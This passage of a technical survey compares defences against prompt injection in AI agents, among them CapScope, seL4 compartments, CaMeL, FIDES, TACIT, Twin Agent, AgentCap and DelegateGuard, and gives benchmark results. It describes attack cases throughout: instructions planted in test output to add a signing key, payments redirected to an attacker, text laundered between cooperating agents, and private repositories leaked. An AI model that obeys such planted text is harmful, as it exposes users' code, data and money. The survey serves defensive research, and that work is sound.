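where e is a kind of effect (reading, writing or executing) and φ is a test that the inputs to the tool call must pass. A capability to write might accept only files inside the project's source folder, and a capability to execute might accept only the command that runs the tests.

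Before any agent opens a file in the repository, a language model receives the developer's request and a list of the project's file names, and proposes what access the whole task will need. Ordinary code checks the proposal and fixes it as the limit on access for the task. Like Progent's first policy, this limit comes from a model that has read no outside text, except here for the file names, which the experiments did not use for attacks. A person can approve an additional capability later, but the agents cannot.

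A second rule narrows access when an agent delegates. The orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work, proposes capabilities for each sub-agent, and the harness installs only those within the ceiling:

granted = { c′ in the request : c′ is no wider than some c in the ceiling }.

A sub-agent that delegates further can pass on only what is in its own store.

Under the third rule, the harness checks each tool call against the calling agent's store and runs it only if a capability there covers it. Otherwise the model gets a refusal and can try something else. The check does not depend on whether the text that led to the call looks malicious.

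### Why the agent that runs the tests cannot edit the source

Suppose a developer asks for a fix to a login module whose tests are failing. The orchestrator assigns one sub-agent, the runner, to run the tests and another, the patcher, to edit the source. An attacker has planted an instruction in the tests' output to add a new signing key to an ordinary source file. If the key were added, the attacker could forge login tokens.

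The runner reads the planted text, but its store contains only capabilities for reading and running the tests, so the harness blocks the call if it tries to write the key. A fixed list of forbidden files and commands would let the edit through, because nothing about the file looks sensitive. A policy written for this task would also allow it, since fixing the bug requires permission to edit source files.

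The runner can still report the request to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator could pass it to the patcher, which has permission to write source files. CapScope therefore removes the direct path from the planted text to the edit but leaves an indirect one, which works only if two more models act on the request.

### What the CapScope experiment measured

The researchers built CapScope into Pi, an open-source coding agent, and ran 300 repairs with the model qwen3.5-flash, 75 in each of the four conditions. They used five small Python projects, each with one bug, and planted the injection in one of five places: the project's readme, an instruction file for agents, a reusable prompt file, a source comment or the test output.

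| Condition | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed policy for every task | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed policy blocked familiar dangers, such as deleting everything or opening key files, but was almost useless against actions that looked like normal project work. Tailoring the policy to the task helped, but a shared policy has to allow everything any agent needs. Because the shared task policy was also in place before the injection, the drop from 33 to 3 is the best evidence here for giving each agent its own access.

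The protection came from the harness, as the model was no better at resisting injection. It attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, but the harness let the call through in only 3. In all three, the injection came through the agent instruction file, which loads automatically and usually reaches the orchestrator first. According to the paper, an attack can still succeed if a sub-agent receives more access than its subtask needs, or if injected text influences how the orchestrator describes the subtask and what access it requests. The second possibility would explain why all three came through a file that the orchestrator reads.

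CapScope completed as many repairs as the shared task policy. Of its seven failures, two happened because the ceiling left out a write the repair needed. In two others, the runner worked out the right edit, but the edit never reached the patcher. In the remaining three, the tests passed but the session ran out of time.

CapScope's effect on running time is harder to judge. Its mean time was more than twice that of ambient authority, but five runs that hit the 15-minute limit raised the mean, and the median was 208 seconds. In 27 of the 34 runs where the model attempted the injected action, it tried more than once, and each refusal added another turn. Every run contained an injection, so the figures don't show how much slower CapScope would be without one. They also come from one model and very small repairs. A large change to an unfamiliar codebase would be more likely to need something that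 the ceiling had left out.

### CapScope as a reference monitor

The paper calls CapScope a reference monitor, not an object-capability system. A reference monitor checks every access against a table. In CapScope, the model still names a file with a string, and the harness looks up whether that agent may use it. The file's name and the right to use it therefore remain separate, although the table allows much less than a developer's full permissions would.

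An injection can still misdirect an agent within its grant. If the patcher may write anywhere in the source folder and a planted comment gets it to name the wrong file there, the harness will allow the edit. The patcher is then a confused deputy, though only within that folder. A purer capability design might give it a reference only to the file with the bug, but someone would first have to know which file that was.

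CapScope also doesn't control what a permitted command does once it starts. Running a project's tests executes the project's code, including any code an attacker has put there, and that code can use whatever the machine makes available. Permitted search commands can read files outside the agent's folder. The paper therefore says that a deployment still needs a sandbox around the process, and other controls if file contents are secret. For an agent on a laptop with saved cloud keys, the sandbox would matter at least as much as the capabilities.

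### Capabilities enforced by the seL4 kernel

A check in the harness fails if an attacker takes over the harness. Alhindi moved the check below the agent, into seL4, which the accounts-payable team ran on. seL4 is a microkernel, an operating system's core reduced to about 10,000 lines of code. Machine-checked proofs show that certain configurations of seL4 do what their specification requires, and that a component can change only what its capabilities allow.

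Alhindi's design runs each agent and each tool in its own isolated compartment. An agent starts with no access. To call a tool function, it needs a capability for a channel to that function, and the kernel refuses the call if the agent doesn't hold one. The kernel stores capabilities in memory that no program can reach, so an agent cannot forge one. This design is closer to Dennis and Van Horn's idea than CapScope's table is, because a compartment has no general way to name another compartment.

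The channels can also identify the caller. Each capability can carry a number called a badge, which is fixed when the capability is created. The kernel delivers the badge with every call. The bank tool in the accounts-payable team used the badge to identify which agent was approving a payment and ignored any name in the request. A manipulated agent could still approve a bad payment, but not under another agent's name.

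To test how much this helps against injection, Alhindi ran the banking and Slack parts of AgentDojo three times with gpt-4o-mini, using 249 cases with an attack and 37 tasks without one. The model received the same list of functions in both configurations tested, but the agent's compartment had channels to all of them in one and only to those the task needed in the other.

| Measure | Channels to every function | Channels the task needed |
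|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded by fooling the model | 48% | 7% |
| Attacks that succeeded with the attacker's own code running as the agent | 248 of 249 | 67 of those 248 |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |

Running the agent on seL4 with every channel open made little difference, and attacks still succeeded 52% of the time in the ordinary version of the benchmark. The improvement came from restricting the functions. A correct check in ordinary software would have refused the same 2,095 calls from a fooled model. The second row of the table shows the kernel's own contribution. There, the attacker has replaced the agent's program, which would remove any check inside it, but the kernel still blocked 181 of the 248 attacks (73%).

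That 73% is also the better guide to an injection's reach, because in the second test a script made every call the attack required, so the result doesn't depend on any model. The 7% depends partly on gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model that sometimes failed to carry out an attack it could have carried out. A newer model would probably follow fewer injections.

Both figures assume nearly ideal permissions. Alhindi took each task's permitted functions from the benchmark's own solution, and an owner who had to choose them before knowing the task would grant more. The ten-point fall in completed tasks was not statistically significant (p = 0.267), but with only 37 tasks the test could easily have missed a real drop. Some tasks failed because the model called a function it didn't need and the kernel blocked the call.

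The prototype also needs more work before it could become a product. It ran on emulated hardware in a configuration that the proofs don't cover. Most agent frameworks cannot run on seL4 without changes, and Alhindi did not measure the prototype's speed.

### A right to send money doesn't say to whom

Every attack that got past the restricted channels used only functions that the user's task required. About half of those that fooled the model used the payment function, which the agent needed to pay a bill, with the attacker as the recipient. The capability let the agent make payments but didn't limit who could receive them, so the model chose the recipient just after reading the attacker's text.

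This is a serious objection, because the actions an attacker wants are usually ones the agent has a good reason to perform. A capability theorist would naturally reply that the right should be attenuated further. Instead of a right to send money, the agent could receive a right to pay one named supplier up to the amount of one order. That works well if somebody knows the supplier's account before the agent reads anything from outside.

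Often nobody knows in advance which values a capability should allow. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the account number is in the invoice, so a trusted program can only put it into a capability by taking it from a document the attacker may have written. A record of where the number came from would help.

### CaMeL: a plan that outside text cannot change

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) keeps such a record. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it using the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address.

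CaMeL divides the work between two models and an interpreter, a program that runs code step by step:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the notes, extracts the two details, fetches the document and sends it.
2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the name and the address. The interpreter stores them as variables, and the planning model never sees their contents.
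4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the inputs and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

The first three steps resemble a design that Willison proposed in 2023. They protect the sequence of actions, because text in the notes never reaches the model that chooses the actions. An attacker who can edit the notes can still replace Bob's address with another, and the program will send the document there even though its steps haven't changed. Willison had not noticed this flaw until the CaMeL paper pointed it out.

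The tags deal with it. The address came from the notes, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted, and a policy can allow the email only if

every source of the recipient's address is trusted.

Otherwise the system can ask the user, or check the address against known contacts. Applied to bank transfers, the same policy answers the objection about payments, because it accepts a recipient taken from the user's own request but not one taken from an email.

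CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they work differently from Hardy's. A tag records a value's history and restricts where the value may go, but it doesn't grant the right to use a resource. An owner could use both, Hardy's kind to limit which functions an agent can call and CaMeL's to limit which values it can pass to them. Alhindi suggests adding argument or data-flow policies to seL4 in a compartment that no agent can bypass.

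### CaMeL's results

Researchers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo several times. Odersky and colleagues reprint the original figures for two models, each tested in 963 attack trials. *SecureClaw* (2026), which describes a competing design, adapted CaMeL's released code and ran it on 629 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks. The percentages in the first two rows below are averages of the original figures for four kinds of work, weighted by the number of trials.

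| Test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with o4-mini-high, original figures | 1 of 963 | About 76% |
| CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Pro, original figures | 0 of 963 | About 45% |
| CaMeL as adapted for *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 31% under attack, 30% without |

The protection hardly varies, but the share of tasks completed varies widely. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL completed about half the tasks in three kinds of work but only 1.4% of the travel tasks. *SecureClaw* reports that its own system completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks to CaMeL's 29, though the designers of a rival system have no incentive to get the best out of CaMeL. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also found a large loss, with CaMeL completing half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks when its policy checks were turned on.

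Part of the loss comes from writing the plan first. Untrusted text can influence which of the plan's branches the interpreter takes, but it can't add a new one. This works well for paying a bill, but not for finding out why a checkout page is slow. An engineer decides what to look at next based on what they found in the last log, so the planning model would have to foresee every possibility. A request to carry out the instructions in a document is an even worse fit, because CaMeL prevents the agent from following them.

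Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden, along with the risk that users will approve requests out of habit. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't rely on more AI, but he is nervous about any system that needs its users to think about security policies.

CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the tool call, so a long task can fail at its last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent cuts a machine off from the network. When a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns an example of the violation, which the planning model can use to repair the plan.

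Garby and colleagues found a more basic problem with CaMeL. Its tags don't record some of the ways secrets can leak, such as through the choices a program makes instead of the values it copies. CaMeL came without a proof that its tracking is sound. Their alternative is a small programming language for agents, with a machine-checked proof that tracked information cannot leak in this way. An agent written in it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

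### When CaMeL agents give each other work

CaMeL protects one agent, but lateral movement often involves several. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested an orchestrator that could call a database agent and a notification agent, with all three running under CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of some job applicants to be sent to a colleague, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database.

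The first two agents behaved as designed. Their planning models never received the planted text, so the text did not change their plans. But the orchestrator's program put the summary into a message to the notification agent, which treated it as a request from its user. That agent's planning model treated the planted text as a trusted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

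The researchers call this boundary laundering. Text that one agent has marked as untrusted loses the mark when it becomes another agent's instructions. The researchers had switched off the policies in this test, but a policy based on sources would probably have failed too, since the notification agent would have recorded the address as coming from its user. The shop's triage and maintenance agents would have the same weakness if each ran CaMeL on its own.

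This problem is also hard to avoid by arranging the agents carefully. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, that any team with this structure and a tool that returns untrusted text fails to protect its overall sequence of actions, even if every member protects its own. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message two channels. One carries instructions written by the calling agent's planning model, and the other carries values taken from outside, with their tags attached. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions.

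On a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is an average over the benchmark's attacks, so it doesn't rule out an attack aimed at the boundary, like the one in the applicant case. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest of the five models.

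### FIDES: labels without a fixed plan

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the last result, so it doesn't have to plan everything in advance. The surrounding program labels every piece of data for trustworthiness and secrecy, much as GitHub Next's design does. If a tool returns something less trusted than what the model has read so far, the program hides it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

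A policy can then set different rules for each input to a call. For a message, it can require that a trusted source determine the recipient but allow the text to come from a web page. FIDES can also limit how much the model learns from hidden text. For example, a separate model might read an email and answer only yes or no to whether it asks for a meeting. An attacker could still make the answer wrong, but couldn't fit an instruction into a yes or no.

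With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the researchers counted 152 successful attacks against a basic agent without policies, 21 against FIDES with its policies off, and none against FIDES with them on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three in the last case, but the researchers examined them and judged that they were not real attacks. With the policies and hidden variables, the agent completed far fewer tasks. The basic agent completed 98.8% of banking tasks without policies, while FIDES completed 52.5% with them. Many of the tasks it could no longer complete required it to read a file and follow the instructions inside. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, handled the variables better and raised the share of travel tasks completed from 41% to 68%.

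### Capabilities that a compiler checks

Odersky and colleagues check the agent's access before its code runs. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes short programs in Scala, and each value's type lists the capabilities that the value can use. The compiler rejects any program that uses a capability its types don't declare. It also rejects any program that would keep a capability beyond the block of code that received it, so access ends when the task's code finishes instead of after a set time.

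The agent receives secret data in a sealed wrapper and may transform it only with functions that cannot write a file, send anything over a network, or have any other outside effect. A separate trusted model can summarise a secret document, but the summary stays sealed from the agent's own model, and only the user sees its contents.

The researchers ran 131 trials with each of two models. Most trials paired a legitimate task with an injection, and the rest were direct requests for secrets. With the wrapper, both models kept the secrets safe in every trial. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. On AgentDojo, TACIT stopped every attack but one, in which the agent quoted a hotel review that recommended a different hotel. Agents writing Scala did nearly as well on their tasks as agents using ordinary tools. On a set of real software faults, MiniMax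 M2.5 fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools.

The guarantee covers only the code that the compiler checks. When the agent starts an outside program, such as a shell command, protection depends on a list of permitted commands instead. The shop's operations agent does much of its work this way, running commands on servers over SSH. TACIT could restrict which servers the agent contacts, but what a command can do on a server depends on the permissions of the account that runs it.

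## Which design would have limited which attack, and at what cost?

No one seems to have published a test that reran the five main attacks against all three designs, so this comparison is based on how each attack succeeded. In the table, "stated" means a company or researcher involved in the case recommended the measure or described its effect. "Inferred" means the judgement follows from the published sequence of events.

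| Attack | Least privilege | Just-in-time access | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Left open. The triage job had a narrow token but shared a cache with the release job (stated) | Narrowed. A short-lived publishing token would have expired before 17 February, but an intruder inside the release job could have used it while the job ran (inferred) | Blocked at the cache, if each job had needed its own capability to write to one (inferred) |
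| GitLost | Blocked at the private repository, if the token had covered only the public one (stated) | Left open. The agent read the private file and replied within one run (inferred) | Left open, if the task gave the agent both private reads and public replies (inferred) |
| Mitiga case | Blocked at the cloud key, if the company had kept it off the laptop (stated) | Narrowed. The theft took under two minutes, but the key would soon have stopped working (stated) | Narrowed. The agent could have opened only the project's files, though its commands would also have needed a sandbox (inferred) |
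| Vertex AI | Narrowed to the storage the agent needed, if the customer had replaced the default identity (stated) | Left open. The platform issues new tokens to a running agent when old ones expire (inferred) | Narrowed to the storage buckets the agent held capabilities for, even with hostile code running as the agent (inferred) |
| ServiceNow | Narrowed. With separate teams, the ticket agent could not have called one that edits records (stated) | Left open. The administrator's task was active when the agent read the ticket (inferred) | Blocked at the handover. The ticket agent could not have passed on a right to edit records that it lacked (inferred) |

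Just-in-time access would have helped in only two rows, both cases where an attacker took a long-lived credential. It would not have limited GitLost, where the attacker needed no stolen credential (*GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*).

Least privilege looks strong partly because of hindsight. After a pipeline's key is stolen from a developer's laptop, it is obvious that the key should not have been there, but before the theft it was one of many credentials. The capability column is the least certain because none of the five accounts describes a system that used capabilities.

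### Cline: a narrow token and a shared cache

The limits on the triage agent's token worked where they applied. Cline checked every commit made to its main branch during the exposure and traced each one to an authorised person or a reviewed contribution. But the limits didn't cover the path through the build cache.

A check on the agent's tool calls could miss the same path. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a signed capability for each tool call, and it assumes that an attacker cannot bypass the tool interface. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor for agents that delegate work to each other, and it does not cover routes that bypass the monitor. These assumptions are normal for such systems, but they don't hold for an agent with a shell on a machine that can write to a shared cache.

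Cline's own fixes removed both the shell and the cache from that path.

### GitLost: a private read and a public reply

GitLost's agent had permission to read private repositories and post public comments. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a class of monitors cannot prevent a leak when an agent has both permissions.

A DelegateGuard capability lists the purposes, data labels, operations and destinations an agent may use. The monitor allows an action if every part of it is on those lists and nobody has revoked the capability or any capability it was derived from. A monitor that ignores the content and amount of text allows a harmless public comment, so it also allows one that contains a secret and has the same author, purpose, label, operation and destination.

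The researchers' test results are consistent with the proof. Of 26 attacks on five office workflows, DelegateGuard let 3 leak data, all in the one workflow that was meant to produce a publicly visible code review. A filter that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks because it couldn't distinguish authorised disclosure from theft. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining capabilities with an explicit decision about what may become public and a check on the content.

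If the agent doesn't need private code, narrowing its access sacrifices much less. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) explains that the workflows are plain Markdown files. GitHub Next describes a setting in those files that limits the agent to one repository or to public ones. The setting can only reduce the access that the token allows.

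An agent that does need private code to answer issues is harder to protect. GitHub Next has designed secrecy labels that would stop private data from going to a public issue. The proof doesn't apply to these labels because they never authorise that combination. But they would also block useful answers based on private code, so a person would have to approve those answers before they were posted.

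### Twin Agent: how much outside text to let through

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a defence lets a small amount of information through. Its Explore Agent reads untrusted text but cannot take privileged actions, while its Safe Agent acts but never sees that text. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and can send it a hint of up to 100 characters for software repairs or 200 for AgentDojo. A detector screens the hints for injections.

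The design relies on the observation that successful injections against recent models tend to be long. A hint can be short because the Explore Agent only has to supply the information the Safe Agent lacks for its next step.

In 232 software repair tasks with an injection in the bug report, GPT-5.2 without a defence fixed 61.2% of the bugs and carried out 97.0% of the attacks. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs and carried out none of the attacks. A version of Twin Agent without hints also resisted every attack but fixed no bugs, because the agent doing the repair never received the bug report.

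On AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Twin Agent reduced attack success from 41.5% to 0.1% and slightly raised task completion, from 61.9% to 62.9%. It completed far fewer of the Slack tasks than the undefended agent, 66.7% compared with 90.5%, but made up the difference in travel, banking and office tasks.

In a smaller test, longer hints increased both the share of bugs fixed and the success of attacks, so an owner can adjust the limit on hint length to suit the task. Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee, because the Safe Agent still reads text that an attacker may have influenced.

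### Tasks lost, time and the work of writing policies

Few studies compare two defences under the same conditions. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, which writes a policy for each task (see the section on least privilege). With GPT-4o on the same 949 attacked AgentDojo cases, AgentCap reduced attack success from 45.63% to 5.09%, and Progent reduced it to about the same level. Under attack, the agent completed 74.88% of users' tasks with AgentCap, 59.64% with Progent and 73.61% with no defence. Progent's policies blocked legitimate calls because they often allowed only the values its model had predicted.

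AgentCap's better result took more human effort. Its designers wrote a policy for each of the four kinds of work, using the tool descriptions and the benchmark's own user tasks, whereas a model wrote Progent's policies. A company would rarely know its agent's tasks that well in advance.

Some of this work grows faster than the number of tools. AgentCap lets an owner forbid an agent from holding certain permissions together, and with n permissions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to consider. A customer-service policy with eight permissions had 28 pairs, and a banking policy with eleven had 55. A program checks the pairs before deployment. In the customer-service policy, it found two conflicting rules that prevented any agent from ever using the permission to delete a customer.

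A mistake in a policy can let attacks through or block legitimate actions. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary external destination to DelegateGuard's policy, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, up from none. A wrong data label blocked all 45 legitimate actions.

The checks themselves take almost no time (less than 0.2 milliseconds each in AgentCap), but extra calls to the model take much longer. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) found that Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and cites figures showing that CaMeL processed roughly 2.8 times as much text. With hints of up to 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much as an undefended agent. CapScope more than doubled the mean repair time.

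Approvals could shorten some of those runs. CapScope's agent often repeated a refused action, and *Authority Is Not a String* suggests that a person could have stopped this by rejecting the first request. The experiment had approvals switched off, so it didn't measure how long people would take or how well they would choose. Narisetty and colleagues see a harder problem in tasks where outside text has to lead to an action, such as adding a meeting proposed in an email to a calendar. Existing systems ask the user to approve the action, which brings back the problem of users approving by habit.

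The designs also differ in how well they fit existing software. Just-in-time access is the easiest to adopt where a service already supports it, as npm did for Cline. Progent can sit between an agent and its tools without changing the agent, and AgentCap wraps tools that use MCP. CapScope needs a host program that can stop a call before it runs. CaMeL requires a rewritten agent, and Alhindi's design requires a different operating system.

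### Why percentages from different papers cannot be ranked

Three groups have tested Progent on AgentDojo, with different results. Its designers reported that attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured a fall from 45.63% to about 5%, and Narisetty and colleagues measured a fall from 25.8% to 4.2%.

The first two tests both used GPT-4o, but the second included two travel attacks that Progent's released code switches off. The third used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with no travel tasks and only eight user tasks from each of the other three groups. In one of those groups, office work, no attack succeeded even without Progent. The 25.8% success rate without Progent is the simple average of the three groups' rates (19.0%, 58.3% and 0%). Leaving out the office tasks would change the averages to about 39% without Progent and 6% with it, even though Progent's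 behavior would be the same.

Researchers who test a rival system may also change its settings. Hu and colleagues gave CaMeL's planning model 3 attempts instead of 10 to save computing time, which lowered CaMeL's task completion rate from about 35% to 30.9%. Studies use different measures, too. CapScope's researchers counted an attack if it left a marker on the disk, while Noyan's percentages for task-based permissions measured how much access the system removed.

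Comparisons within one study are much more reliable than comparisons across studies, provided the same model faces the same attacks. Even then, a difference in completed tasks may reflect how much effort someone put into writing the policies.

### Protection against attackers who know the defence

Most of these figures come from attacks designed before the defence existed. Narisetty and colleagues warn that this makes a defence look stronger than it is. They cite a study of twelve defences that work by training the model or filtering its text. The original papers for most of these defences reported almost no successful attacks, but attacks designed with each defence in mind succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

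In their June 2026 evaluation, they gave Progent a similar test and repeated it three times. An attack written with knowledge of Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. The new wording probably made the agent less likely to obey, so the attack may have been weak. The result is consistent with checks outside the model being harder to defeat than filters, but one handwritten attack on one small model isn't enough to establish that.

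In this test, Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds its security tools on the same principle as Progent, so they have an interest in the approach succeeding.

Hu and colleagues tested Twin Agent against a stronger, automatically optimised attack. It took over the Explore Agent completely, but the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in only 11 of 232 tasks (4.7%). They reran those 11 tasks five times each, and the Safe Agent did not carry out the harmful action in any of the 55 runs. If every run had a 4.7% chance of failure, 55 clean runs would occur about 7% of the time (0.953⁵⁵), so the original failures look more like chance than weaknesses in particular tasks. If so, fixing individual cases would do little. Hu and colleagues suggest a better detector, or several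 runs followed by a vote, which would raise the running cost further.

AgentCap stopped every attack with GPT-5.4 on two benchmarks, but both used fixed attacks. Its designers leave tests against adaptive attackers for future work.

### Conflux: evaluating the whole system

An evaluation can also avoid depending on a particular set of attacks by assuming that the model could propose any action. This system-level evaluation checks whether the surrounding software enforces its rule whatever the model proposes. *Conflux*, from November 2026, distinguishes it from a model benchmark, which measures how well a model resists known attacks, and a policy audit, which checks whether an organisation's permissions match its intentions.

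The paper gives a short proof that the model's judgement can't provide such a guarantee. Suppose two documents contain the same text, but only one of their authors has permission for the action requested. A defence that checks only the text has to treat the documents alike, so it either allows a forbidden action or refuses a permitted one. To avoid both errors, the defence needs a record of who wrote each document.

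Conflux, the paper's defence, uses that record to block an action if anyone who influenced it lacks permission to perform it. The permissions come from the organisation's existing access-control system, so nobody has to write a separate policy. But the record of influence has to be complete.

In a test with 351 scripted cases, the rule's results depended on the accuracy of that record. When the rule checked only the person who made the request, it allowed all 208 tasks that could be done safely, but also all 48 vulnerable ones. When it checked everyone who might have written part of the input, it blocked all 48 but also refused 35 of the safe tasks (17%). With an exact record of the contributors, it allowed every safe task and blocked every vulnerable one.

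The paper's system-level evaluator also replaces the language model with a source that can propose any valid action, then explores possible sequences of actions up to a set limit. Its results apply only to the small models of a defence that the researchers gave it, and don't show that a real product follows the same rule. The paper makes no claim about usefulness. Its AgentDojo runs only read data, so they don't test whether Conflux stops harmful actions.

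### Combining scope, duration and delegation

Least privilege limits what a grant covers, just-in-time access limits how long it lasts, and capabilities can control who may pass it to whom. AgentCap puts all of these limits on one signed token. In its banking policy, a token for sending money covers one kind of action on one resource, expires after 30 seconds and allows one call. The policy also requires the recipient's account to appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request.

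An agent can pass a token to another agent in the same session only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d,

where a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls left, e the expiry time and d the number of further handovers allowed. The marked letters describe the new token. The second agent therefore never gets more calls or more time. This rule doesn't let the first agent narrow the resource, though, while CapScope can reduce access from a whole folder to a single file.

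One of AgentCap's controlled tests shows that a time limit isn't enough. With only a time limit and a call budget, the agent made eight calls before the budget ran out. The full system completed the legitimate work and blocked all three malicious calls.

When somebody cancels a task, the permissions delegated for it have to end too. In DelegateGuard, revoking a capability revokes every capability derived from it. In five tests, an agent tried to continue after its task had been cancelled. A fixed list of permitted destinations allowed all five attempts, and DelegateGuard refused them all.

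The online shop could use the same combination for its maintenance agent. A ticket about a slow page would give the agent the right to restart the checkout server once within ten minutes. The agent couldn't pass this right on, and closing the ticket would end it early. An injection in the ticket could still cause an unnecessary restart, but it couldn't use this right to reach the other servers.

AgentCap's forbidden pairs could also help with GitLost, because an owner could prevent an agent from having both private read access and the right to post publicly in the same session. GitLost's agent would then have been unable to publish what it read, but a genuine issue that needed an answer from private code would have had to wait for a person.
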